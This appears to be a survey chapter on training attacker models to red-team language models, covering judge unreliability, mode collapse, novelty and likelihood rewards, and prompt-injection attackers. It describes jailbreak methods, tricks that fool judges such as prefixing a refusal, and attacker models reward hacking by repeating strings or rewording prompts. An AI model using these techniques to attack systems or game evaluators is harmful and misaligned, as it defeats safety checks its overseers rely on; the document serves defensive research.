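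In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people check 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The replies came from five jailbreak methods and four open-weight models. According to the published counts, only 1,437 (22 per cent) were harmful. The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but it also reports that low harm scores were the most common, which fits the counts. Four other judges were right little more than half the time when tested on an even mix of harmful and harmless replies from this set.

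The set excludes the plain refusals that most judges classify correctly, so these results don't mean that judges perform at chance on all replies. One of the four judges was a classifier from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested this classifier on 596 human-labeled replies from its own validation set and found it 90 per cent accurate. On the replies that Schwinn and colleagues collected from Llama 3.1 8B without any attack, its accuracy was as low as 45 per cent.

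Schwinn and colleagues also compared two related attacks. GCG uses gradients to find a string of tokens that makes the target agree to a request, and GCG-REINFORCE adds the judge's verdict as a reward. One judge scored a harmful reply above a harmless one with probability 0.64 for GCG and 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE, which is slightly worse than guessing. This result comes from one judge and one target, but we would expect it if training on verdicts finds the judge's errors. Searching without training can also find them. In one comparison, an attack that tries up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each request had the highest success rate before a correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

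Judges also miss harm. Gao tested three small language models as judges, and they recognized between 6 and 65 per cent of the harmful replies. Adding a sentence of refusal before the harmful text reversed 39 to 88 per cent of their correct verdicts. An attacker model trained with such a judge will often get no reward for eliciting a harmful reply that begins with a refusal.

The clearest example from reinforcement learning comes from a bank, where Liu, Kemik and colleagues trained an attacker model against the safeguards of a financial-services chatbot (*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, 2026). The language model Opus 4.8 judged whether each attack had caused a policy violation. The researchers picked out 274 attacks that the judge had counted as successes, but for reasons that suggested it had seen a different fault from the one the attack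 was meant to cause. One of the researchers reviewed these attacks and found that all 274 had missed their goal. The team chose these cases because they looked suspicious, so the result doesn't show how common the error is.

In another task, the attacker model had to write a prompt that hid a given piece of personal data from a detector. The model could appear to succeed by leaving the data out, so Liu and colleagues gave no reward unless the prompt contained it.

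### Checking a judge

Researchers usually check the judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that its combination of three automated judges agreed with the researchers' own labels on 89.0 per cent of 600 replies. The researchers then reviewed every disagreement without seeing the earlier verdicts. An agreement rate like this is weak evidence that the judge is reliable on targets that rarely fail, because a few false alarms there can outnumber the real successes.

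Comparing judges with each other takes fewer resources and can reveal problems. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) applied two judges to the same replies in Garak, a popular testing tool. The judges disagreed on more than 5 per cent of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. The choice of judge can even change which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that, judged by fixed rules, succeeded against Claude Haiku 24 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40 per cent. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet. Comparing judges can still miss errors they share. In Schwinn and colleagues' study, for example, the judges were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong.

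Judges are more accurate when they have a record of what happened. In *SynChain* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, a language model judged attacks from logs and the files the attacks produced. Its verdicts matched human judgments in 96 of 100 cases, and all four errors were false alarms.

Researchers can also correct the success rate. If people confirm a share $p$ of the flagged replies, and a request has $K$ flagged replies, the chance that at least one is real is

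$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

With $p$ = 0.22, this gives 22 per cent for one flagged reply and 92 per cent for ten. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) applies this correction to an attack optimized on a judge's scores. The corrected success rate was lower, but still clearly higher than that of the unoptimized version, so part of the gain was real.

The formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent, which is unlikely after mode collapse. The judge may make the same mistake on ten near-copies of one prompt, so ten flagged replies can be little more evidence than one, and the chance of a real failure can stay close to 22 per cent. Someone has to read the prompts and replies to notice this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also recommends reading them, after an attacker model learned to earn its reward by repeating a string many times.

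## Rewarding the attacker for new prompts

If an attacker model writes the same successful prompt a thousand times, the developer learns about only one failure. Hong and colleagues tried to prevent this repetition by rewarding the attacker model for prompts unlike those it had already written. They named the method curiosity-driven red teaming after an older reinforcement learning technique that rewards a program for reaching unfamiliar situations.

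### Why the attacker model repeats itself

Hong and colleagues blame mode collapse on two features of the usual objective. It rewards only success, so the best policy is to write the most successful prompt every time. It also gives no extra reward for a prompt the attacker model hasn't tried before, so a policy can stay random while still choosing among the same five prompts.

Sinha and colleagues note that policies often collapse even when several outputs earn the same reward. This starts because the policy gradient multiplies each prompt's advantage by its probability. Suppose three prompts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as in the earlier toy example, but the rewards are now 0, 0.9 and 0.9. The average reward is 0.45, so both successful prompts have an advantage of 0.45, but the gradient is 0.135 for one and 0.09 for the other. With the same step size of 5, a single update raises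 the ratio between their probabilities from 1.5 to 1.9, only because one was already more common.

With larger models, the narrowing can be gradual. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker model to make a chatbot answer harmful requests, rewarding it only for success. After 24 updates, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request had fallen to 61 to 63 per cent of its starting value in all three runs, while the share of first attempts that succeeded had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, however, the distance rose before it fell, in one case to 166 per cent of its starting value, so a researcher who stopped early could have concluded that training increases variety.

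### Why a stronger penalty or more randomness doesn't fix it

Hong and colleagues tried several strengths of the KL penalty and, like Perez and colleagues, found that more varied prompts came with fewer successes. A strong penalty keeps the attacker model close to a reference model that is a poor attacker.

The penalty also can't make rare prompts common. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that under a KL penalty, outputs with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model. If the reference model writes one successful prompt 99 times as often as another with the same reward, the trained model will too, whatever the value of $\beta$.

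How much the penalty reduces performance depends on the task. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes that the penalty works well when the starting model is capable and can block learning when it isn't. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a penalty with $\beta$ = 0.3 preserved variety on one task while the model still solved 82.5 per cent of problems within eight tries. On another task, the model solved only 20.7 per cent with the same penalty, compared with 81.6 per cent for a method that rehearsed earlier correct solutions. Red teaming a well-behaved target probably resembles the second task, because an ordinary language model rarely writes a prompt that works.

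Raising the sampling temperature is another common remedy. The software divides the logits by the temperature before applying softmax, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. If a collapsed policy gives one token a probability of 0.999 and another 0.001, a temperature of 2 lowers the first only to 0.97. Training at the higher temperature can also cancel the effect by making the model's logits larger. Hong and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 and got more variety, but far less than with their own method. Temperature sampling doesn't take earlier prompts into account, so it can't steer the attacker model away from them.

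### The objective term by term

Hong and colleagues add three terms to the usual objective. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \lambda_B B_{\mathrm{BLEU}}(x) + \lambda_C B_{\mathrm{cos}}(x)\,\big]$$

- $R(y)$ is the judge's toxicity probability for the target's output.
- The KL penalty has a weight of only 0.001.
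- The *entropy bonus*, $-\lambda_E \log \pi(x)$, is larger for prompts that the attacker model rarely writes. Its weight is 0.01.
- $B_{\mathrm{BLEU}}$ is minus the prompt's Self-BLEU score, with all the prompts written so far in training as references.
- $B_{\mathrm{cos}}$ is minus the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and those of all earlier prompts. The published formula is a sum, but Hong and colleagues describe the term as having the same range as the judge's score, so it is presumably an average.

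Both novelty rewards have a weight of 1.

The entropy bonus partly undoes the KL penalty. Without the novelty rewards, the best policy would be

$$\pi^*(x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda_E)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta+\lambda_E}\right)$$

With these weights, the exponent on $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is 1/11. If the reference model considers one text a million times less likely than another, the attacker model's best policy makes it only 3.5 times less likely if their rewards are equal. This weakens the protection against junk text. Yet a reward 0.1 higher still makes a prompt about 8,900 times as likely, other things being equal. The entropy bonus is therefore far too small to stop the policy from concentrating on the best prompts, so the novelty rewards have to prevent this.

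The following example leaves out the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. The attacker model has written ten prompts, and eight are copies of prompt A.

| Prompt | Judge's score | Self-BLEU | Average cosine similarity | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A again | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.84 | −0.94 |
| B, new and slightly weaker | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C, new but harmless | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
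| B, a second time | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.36 | −0.56 |

B scores much higher than A, although A is better at producing toxic text. Once the attacker model has written B, repeating it also scores lower, so training shifts toward other prompts. But C also scores higher than A, because the objective adds novelty to success and can therefore favor a new prompt that fails over an old one that works. Hong and colleagues list the need to tune the novelty weights as a limitation.

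The two novelty rewards also differ in how much a single matching prompt affects them. One exact copy among the references raises Self-BLEU to its maximum but hardly changes the average cosine similarity. One close paraphrase among 40,000 earlier prompts also barely changes the average, and Self-BLEU won't detect it if it uses different words. The attacker model can therefore reword a rare earlier prompt while losing little reward. DiveR-CT, a later method that Zheng and colleagues reimplemented, compares a prompt with its nearest neighbors instead of the whole history.

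### From film reviews to Dolly

The attacker model was the smallest GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. A RoBERTa classifier for hate speech supplied the reward and was also used to decide which outputs counted as toxic, at thresholds from 0 to nearly 1. The main experiments used three random seeds for each method. The success rates cover every prompt generated during training, not just those from the finished attacker model.

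In the text continuation task, the attacker model saw the first four words of a film review and added at most ten tokens. The target, a GPT-2 of the same size fine-tuned on film reviews, continued the text. Curiosity-driven training produced about as many toxic continuations as ordinary reinforcement learning and much more variety, measured by both wording and embedding distance.

Hong and colleagues then removed terms to see which ones mattered. The entropy bonus alone slightly raised the success rate and embedding distance but left Self-BLEU unchanged. The Self-BLEU reward improved both measures of variety, and all three terms together gave the most variety. Raising the entropy weight to 1 sharply reduced the success rate.

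For instruction following, the attacker model read three ordinary instructions and continued the list with a fourth. Hong and colleagues added a penalty from a gibberish detector to every reinforcement learning method. The targets were Dolly, a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on instructions. Here curiosity increased the success rate as well as the variety of prompts. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration helps because toxic replies are harder to find in this task.

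Of the nine published prompts that ordinary reinforcement learning produced for Dolly, eight ask for the difference between two groups of people, in nearly the same words. The nine from the curiosity-driven attacker model vary much more, though five are sexually explicit. Some of the nine break off in mid-sentence, which exploits Dolly's tendency to finish a sentence instead of following the instruction.

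Each method generated 120,000 prompts against Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5. Curiosity-driven training found about 50,000 different prompts whose replies scored above 0.9, while Hong and colleagues report around 500 for the other methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning also varied widely between runs, finding 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 such prompts in four runs against GPT-3.5. These counts treat prompts as different if their text differs at all, so they are weak evidence of how many kinds of failure the method found.

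### Polite replies counted as toxic

Hong and colleagues report that their small attacker model found 196 prompts that drew replies classed as toxic from LLaMA2-7b-chat, which its developer had trained with human feedback to avoid such replies. In a pilot study, 16 people each spent five minutes trying to do the same, and none of their 100 prompts drew a reply that scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

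The printed replies don't support the claim. Hong and colleagues show 14 different examples, and nearly all are polite objections to a confused or harmless question. The reply closest to an insult says that a Chinese cook has no personal life. When asked how to tell whether a cat is a good friend, LLaMA2 explained that cats can't be friends with people, and the classifier gave this a toxicity probability of 0.99. LLaMA2 was following its opening instructions to explain why a question made no sense, though its explanations were often wrong.

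This test used a different judge, a RoBERTa classifier trained on the ToxiGen data. The setup was otherwise the same as for Dolly, where the attacker model wrote 40,000 prompts, so 196 would be about 0.5 per cent of the total. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of harmless replies could produce all 196 even if no reply was toxic. The comparison with people is also weak, because someone trying to provoke an insult wouldn't think of asking about cats.

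The judge was more accurate on Dolly, but it still made too many errors to ignore. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4 label 3,000 replies for each method and report that 71 per cent of the replies the judge flagged were toxic. But in the published breakdown, as labeled, GPT-4 and the judge both classified 23.6 per cent of the replies as toxic, and the judge alone flagged another 20.9 per cent, so GPT-4 agreed with only 53 per cent of the judge's flags. They instructed GPT-4 to count anything that could make anyone uncomfortable, so a stricter definition would probably lower the figure. Two other toxicity classifiers agreed closely with the judge (correlations of 0.95 and 0.92), but one of them was the ToxiGen classifier that flagged the reply about cats.

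### Separating variety from toxicity

*ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, EACL 2026) splits training into two stages. In the first, the attacker, a model based on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, learns only to write prompts that differ from others in the same batch in both wording and embedding. A separate text model then paraphrases these prompts, and the most novel versions go on to the second stage.

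That stage adds toxicity. The target answers each prompt several times, and only the most toxic answer counts. Its score passes through a curve whose threshold rises during training, so the attacker model gets credit for mildly toxic replies early on and needs worse ones later. Toxicity has a weight of 6 and novelty a weight of 0.25. Lee and Lee call the update reward-weighted maximum likelihood, but each prompt's weight is

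$$A(x) = \frac{R(x)}{\bar R} - 1 = \frac{R(x) - \bar R}{\bar R}$$

where $\bar R$ is the batch average. This is the ordinary advantage divided by the average reward, so for freshly sampled prompts the update is essentially a policy gradient.

To choose the final model, they take the harmonic mean of variety and toxicity, which is low if either is low. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5. The table gives their results against the same 1-billion-parameter Llama. Toxicity is the highest score that Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, gives to any of the replies to a prompt.

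| Method | Self-BLEU | Toxicity | Harmonic mean | Harm rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven (Hong and colleagues) | 0.466 | 0.158 | 0.244 | 0.333 |
| Gradient-based (Wichers and colleagues) | 0.403 | 0.467 | 0.524 | 0.383 |
| Sampling in proportion to reward | 0.433 | 0.568 | 0.567 | 0.467 |
| CALM, with a novelty reward for every token | 0.232 | 0.610 | 0.680 | 0.517 |
| ToxiPrompt | 0.030 | 0.651 | 0.779 | 0.850 |

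For the last column, three people rated 20 of each method's 30 most harmful replies. ToxiPrompt's prompts also worked on models it hadn't trained against, with toxicity scores of 0.595 for Qwen3-4B and 0.546 for Mistral-7B. Sampling in proportion to reward scored almost the same on Mistral-7B, at 0.543.

ToxiPrompt's near-perfect variety score seems to overstate how varied its prompts are. Lee and Lee print the five prompts that drew the most toxic replies, and each is largely a string of obscene words from several languages. Such strings seldom share a run of words, so they score as highly varied on Self-BLEU, although a reader would recognize the same trick in all five. One of the five replies only recommends treating the issue sensitively, yet Perspective scored it 0.761.

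Zheng and colleagues had already warned that earlier evaluations counted unreadable prompts toward variety. When they compared five methods, they excluded prompts that a gibberish detector rejected. None of the five scored above 0.5 on a measure that multiplies each prompt's toxicity by its novelty. DiveR-CT, which sets a limit on gibberish instead of adding a fixed penalty, did better than curiosity-driven training. Their own method, the sixth tested, scored highest, but they had trained it on the same novelty score that they used in the evaluation.

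### New wording for the same attack

Even readable prompts with different wording can exploit the same weakness. A question about being invisible and one about having no rules to follow may draw the same bad reply for the same reason. Hong and colleagues' rewards compare the prompts but don't account for why they worked.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* found that successful attacks from an untrained Qwen3-8B were slightly more varied than those from the best trained attacker models. A reward for variety sometimes improved both variety and success on unfamiliar goals, but it made training less stable, and some runs produced very poor attackers.

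*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source makes an AI system follow an outsider's instruction. It examined two earlier attacker models, RL-Hammer and PISmith. RL-Hammer had been tested with rewards much like Hong and colleagues', and it had earned them by changing capital letters, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text. PISmith used an entropy bonus.

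PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the training tasks against Qwen3-4B, and RL-Hammer on 33.39 per cent. He and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B to resist each set of attacks. Under the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks, the model trained on PISmith's larger set failed on 47.5 per cent of the test tasks, and the model trained on RL-Hammer's set failed on 27.5 per cent. The gap was only one or two of the 40 test tasks in three other comparisons, so the evidence that a larger set of successful attacks can be worse training data comes mainly from one pair of results.

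Their remedy is to reward new strategies instead of new wording. A language model describes how each successful attack works, and an algorithm reduces these descriptions to a short list of recurring strategies. Another language model rates how completely the list explains a new attack, on a scale that He and colleagues convert to a number $E$ between 0 and 1. The novelty reward is

$$r = \text{success} \times (1 - E)$$

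where success is 1 or 0. A successful attack that the list explains almost fully, with $E$ = 0.9, earns 0.1, while one with a largely new strategy and $E$ = 0.2 earns 0.8. An attack that fails earns nothing however new it is, so prompt C from the earlier example would get no novelty reward. He and colleagues rebuild the list during training and keep the old strategies on it, which stops the attacker model from cycling back to them.

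To check coverage, they measured how well each attacker model's strategies explained attacks from a separate collection. RL-Hammer's score leveled off near 0.20 against Qwen3-4B and 0.35 against Llama 3.1 8B, while the new method reached about 0.60 and 0.77. Language models described the attacks and graded the explanations, so errors in either step could make a repeated strategy look new.

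## Toxic replies to ordinary-sounding text

ToxiPrompt's strings of obscene words drew toxic replies, but few users would type such a string. Liu, Hardy and colleagues (2024) argue in *ASTPrompter* that red teaming should concentrate on failures likely to come up in normal use. They give their attacker model more reward when the target model assigns the attacker's text a higher probability.

A later version of *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two more reasons to look for ordinary-looking prompts. The first is that they are harder to filter out, a point also made in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024). The second, still an untested hypothesis in 2024, is that they are more useful as negative examples when a developer retrains the target.

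### The likeliest way to fail

The idea comes from adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used on prototypes of a collision avoidance system for aircraft. A tester who can choose any events at all can nearly always cause an accident in a simulator. Another car can swerve into the lane at the last moment, for example, and no driver could avoid it. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure:

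$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to a failure at time } T$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the simulation and $x_t$ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. Suppose a crash can follow from either a swerve with a probability of one in a million or two sensor errors with a probability of one in a hundred each. The two errors together have a probability of one in 10,000, so the method should return that path.

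Lee and colleagues turn this into reinforcement learning by rewarding the attacker at each step with the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. At the end, the attacker gets a bonus for a failure or a penalty that grows with how far the aircraft missed each other. If the bonus is large enough, the attacker's best strategy is to find a failure first and then look for a more probable way to cause it. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars, where deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than a tree search did.

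### Scoring toxicity and likelihood together

In ASTPrompter the disturbances are pieces of text. The attacker model adds a text $x$ to a conversation $h$, and the target continues with $y$. The reward is

$$R = T(y) + 0.5\,T(x,y) + 0.1\,\frac{\log p_{\mathrm{target}}(x \mid h)}{|x|}$$

$T$ is a toxicity score between 0 and 1 from the public classifier Detoxify. The first term scores the reply alone and the second scores the whole exchange, because two harmless texts can be toxic together. In the third term, $|x|$ is the number of tokens, so the fraction is minus the logarithm of the text's perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the target's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

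Suppose the replies and exchanges for two prompts all score 0.8 for toxicity. Prompt A has a perplexity of 20, and prompt B, which is oddly worded, has a perplexity of 400.

| Prompt | Reply | Exchange | Perplexity term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.60 |

A gets the higher reward. B would match it only if both of B's toxicity scores rose to 1, so with these weights a 20-fold increase in perplexity offsets 0.2 points of toxicity.

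This differs from adaptive stress testing in two ways. Toxicity is one term in a sum instead of a condition every solution has to meet, so the attacker model can accept less toxicity in exchange for more likely text. Dividing by the number of tokens also removes the effect of length. At a perplexity of 20, a text of five tokens has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and a text of 20 tokens about 10⁻²⁶, but the third term is the same for both.

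### Learning from pairs over three turns

Liu and colleagues train the attacker model with identity preference optimization (IPO), which, like DPO, learns from pairs of texts. For a preferred text $x^+$ and a worse one $x^-$, the loss is

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(x^+)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^-)}{\pi(x^-)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^+)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right]^2$$

IPO trains the model toward a fixed gap between the two texts, whereas DPO's loss always falls as the gap widens. At the chosen $\beta$ of 0.01, IPO's target gap is 50, which means the odds in favor of the better text should grow by a factor of $e^{50}$. This allows the attacker model to move very far from its starting point. The size of the difference in reward also doesn't affect IPO training, so A's lead of 0.30 over B has the same effect as a lead of 0.01 would.

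The pairs come from a branching conversation. It starts with a harmless comment from Reddit, and the attacker model writes two possible continuations. The target responds to each, and the reward determines which continuation is better. Both branches then continue in the same way, so three turns give 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pairs. The researchers generate new pairs throughout training, so the attacker model learns from its current behavior. They rank each pair by the reward for that turn alone, so a text gets no credit for toxicity it leads to one turn later.

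Toxic replies are rare at first, so half of the training pairs come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. The program cuts an opening at a random point, has the attacker model complete it, and marks the real second half as better, assuming it is always more toxic than the model's version. This assumption is plausible early in training, but less so once the attacker model has learned to write toxic text, because most of the openings are not toxic.

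### Predictable text and toxic replies

The targets were GPT-2, the larger GPT-2 XL and TinyLlama, a newer small model. None was a chatbot or had been trained to avoid toxic text. The table shows the share of replies that Detoxify scored above 0.5 in three-turn conversations, with the perplexity of the attack text in brackets. The perplexities are converted from average logarithms.

| Attack text from | GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | TinyLlama |
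|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy of the target | 2.7% (22) | 2.9% (32) | 2.9% (13) |
| Crowdworkers (Bot-Adversarial Dialogue) | 4.3% (85) | 7.6% (67) | 8.1% (308) |
| Model fine-tuned on RealToxicityPrompts | 11.4% (57) | 14.9% (63) | 12.4% (36) |
| Attacker trained against GPT-2 | 33.3% (22) | 43.7% (35) | 32.6% (59) |
| Attacker trained against the same target | as above | 26.0% (3) | 88.8% (8) |

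The GPT-2 attacker's text is as predictable as ordinary GPT-2 output and draws 12 times as many toxic replies. It also draws toxic replies from the two models it never trained against. These results come from a single run per setting, and Detoxify supplied both the reward and the final scores.

GPT-2 XL's own attacker did worse against it than the smaller GPT-2 attacker, probably because its training favored predictability too heavily. Its perplexity of 3 is far below that of ordinary text. In the one conversation that Liu and colleagues print, this attacker and its target produce bland reflections on how the world has changed, and the same question recurs in slightly different words, which is an easy way to lower perplexity.

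Text written by people has the highest perplexity in every column, partly because the attacker models sampled at a low temperature, which favors predictable words. But the third term of the reward measures how likely the *target* is to write the text, not how likely a user is to write it. This term suits a model that continues its own output better than a chatbot that answers messages from people.

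### Fluent prompts can be hostile

Most of the successful attack texts were not harmless. Liu and colleagues describe three recurring strategies: raising political subjects such as abortion or gun control, introducing sexual content (often violent), and swearing. At least one of these strategies had usually appeared by the third turn. The researchers acknowledge that their attacker models generally use toxic text to get toxic replies.

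Removing parts of the training helps explain why. These results are for GPT-2 against GPT-2.

| Training | Perplexity | Toxic replies | Toxic exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 22 | 33.3% | 85.9% |
| No reward for a toxic reply | 18 | 29.1% | 83.8% |
| No reward for a toxic exchange | 16 | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| No perplexity term | 53 | 74.9% | 93.4% |
| No pairs from RealToxicityPrompts | 21 | 23.6% | 76.8% |
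| Neither perplexity term nor those pairs | 54 | 83.2% | 95.4% |

The attack nearly stops working without the reward for a toxic exchange, the only term that rewards the attacker model for toxicity in its own text. With the complete reward, more than half of all exchanges count as toxic even though the reply alone does not. An insult that gets a polite reply can still earn up to 0.5 points. Because an untrained attacker gets a toxic reply less than 3 per cent of the time, both replies in most early pairs are harmless. In those pairs, the more hostile text tends to win the comparison unless its wording is much stranger.

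The perplexity term doesn't prevent this, since it only measures how predictable the words are. Insults are common on the web, so a language model can assign them fairly high probability. Abuse in the first turn makes more abuse likely, which reduces the penalty further. The term does improve the wording. Without it, the attacker model wrote little more than lists of sexual terms and swear words, though those lists drew more than twice as many toxic replies.

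Hostile text needn't contain swear words. *TriEval* (2026) describes ToxiGen, a collection of prompts about groups of people, as subtle enough to get past obvious filters. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), four instruction-tuned models responded to ToxiGen prompts with toxic text 34 to 40 per cent of the time.

To find harmless prompts, a researcher has to score the prompt's content as well as its predictability. Liu and colleagues suggest a penalty for toxicity in the attacker's own text. Perez and colleagues' attacker wrote mostly inoffensive questions without such a penalty, but it wasn't rewarded for making them offensive.

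### How often harmless openings turn toxic without an attacker

An attacker's success rate is easier to interpret next to the rate for text that nobody chose for its effect on the model. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut them in half and had five language models continue each opening half 25 times. The Perspective classifier scored the openings and the continuations, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as toxic. By this measure, 77,272 of the openings were non-toxic.

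GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48 per cent of the non-toxic openings, and GPT-3 for 50 per cent. The lowest rate before any attempt to reduce toxicity was 44 per cent, for a model set to produce text like Wikipedia's. Blocking a list of swear words and slurs lowered GPT-2's rate only to 43 per cent, while further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23 per cent.

These rates are high because each opening was continued 25 times, and one toxic continuation was enough to count. If all openings were equally risky, a 48 per cent chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would mean a 2.6 per cent chance for each. Since some openings are riskier than others, the true average must be higher. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the measurement with GPT-2 and found that 4.2 per cent of single continuations were toxic. ASTPrompter,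 which used Reddit comments and a different classifier, found a fairly close rate of 2.7 per cent for its untrained attacker.

Even so, the openings were riskier than everyday text. Gehman and colleagues took equal numbers of sentences from four toxicity ranges, so about half of the full sentences were toxic, but only 22 per cent of the openings were. So at least a third of the "harmless" openings must come from sentences that a person had finished in a toxic way. Some openings stopped just as a quotation or a crude idiom began. The classifier also made mistakes, agreeing with the researchers' judgments on only 80 per cent of a sample of GPT-2's texts.

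Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) made the most recent similar comparison in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, using the same classifier but smaller sets of toxic and non-toxic openings.

| Model | Toxicity rate, non-toxic openings | Toxicity rate, toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.7% | 99.5% |
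| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4.7% | 79.3% |

The "Instruct" versions, which were trained further to follow instructions, have rates for non-toxic openings that are five to eight times lower. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu describe the percentages as average toxicity scores, but one model's average would then be 0.99, which is impossible because they give its average *maximum* score as 0.84. The percentages are more likely the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation, as in 2020. That share depends on the number of tries, so it is unsafe to conclude that models have improved since GPT-3's 50 per cent. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, add that Perspective also changes over time, so they rescored every method they compared.

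These models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the leading chatbots of 2026 have had much more safety training. Tests of newer systems often leave out the harmless openings. For example, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) tests reasoning models only on toxic openings.

A low rate of toxic replies can still produce many failures in a widely used product. *GLaM* (2021) called one toxic suggestion in a hundred very problematic. The number of toxic replies users see from a prompt depends on both how often the prompt comes up and how often it draws a toxic reply, and ASTPrompter's reward can rank prompts quite differently. Suppose prompt P appears in one conversation in 1,000 and draws a toxic reply 1 per cent of the time, while Q appears in one in a million and draws one 90 per cent of the time. In a million conversations, P causes ten toxic replies and Q about one. Yet P's average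 reward is −0.12 and Q's is 1.07, assuming both prompts are five tokens long, the target model's probabilities match real use, and toxicity scores are 1 for a toxic reply and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues suggest studying toxicity weighted by probability as a way to set the reward's terms.

That would require estimating very small failure rates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering the target's internal activations to make harmful outputs more common, sampling from this unsafe version, and reweighting each sample by its probability under the original model. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would most likely find no failures.

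## Sampling many kinds of attack instead of the best one

Novelty rewards and likelihood terms change which prompt scores highest, but training still pushes the attacker model to raise its average score. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, instead proposes training the attacker to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so a prompt with two thirds of the best prompt's reward should appear two thirds as often. The researchers train the attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a method that drug researchers also use to propose many promising molecules instead of one.

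Suppose two families of prompts contain the same number of texts. Every prompt in the first earns a reward of 0.9, and every prompt in the second earns 0.6. An attacker model that maximizes reward ends up writing only prompts from the first family. A model that samples prompts in proportion to their reward draws 0.9/1.5 = 60 per cent from the first family and 40 per cent from the second. A family's share also depends on its size, so if the second had ten times as many texts as the first, its share would be 87 per cent.

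### Toxicity multiplied by naturalness

The reward has two factors:

$$R(x) \;=\; \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log t(x,y)\big]\Big)\;\cdot\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

Here $t(x,y)$ is the judge's probability that the reply $y$ to the prompt $x$ is toxic. The first factor is higher for prompts that draw toxic replies, and the second is higher for prompts whose wording is likely under a reference language model. Lee, Kim and colleagues estimate the average from five replies and set $\beta$ = 0.1 and $\gamma$ = 1.

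With these settings, the sampler is much less even than in the example. If every reply to a prompt gets the same score $t$, the first factor is $t^{10}$. Toxicity scores of 0.9 and 0.6 then give shares of 98 and 2 per cent, close to what a maximizer would do. A 60–40 split would need $\beta$ = 1.

Because the formula averages logarithms, a single polite reply lowers the reward sharply. Four replies that score 0.9 and one that scores 0.01 earn the same reward as five that score 0.37. The formula therefore favors prompts that work nearly every time, unlike Perez and colleagues' reward, which favored prompts that occasionally draw an extreme reply.

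The naturalness factor can far outweigh toxicity. Lee, Kim and colleagues list three grammatical prompts that all drew replies with very high toxicity scores. The prompts' log-probabilities under the reference model were about −83, −88 and −26, so the reward for the third was more than $10^{24}$ times the reward for either of the others.

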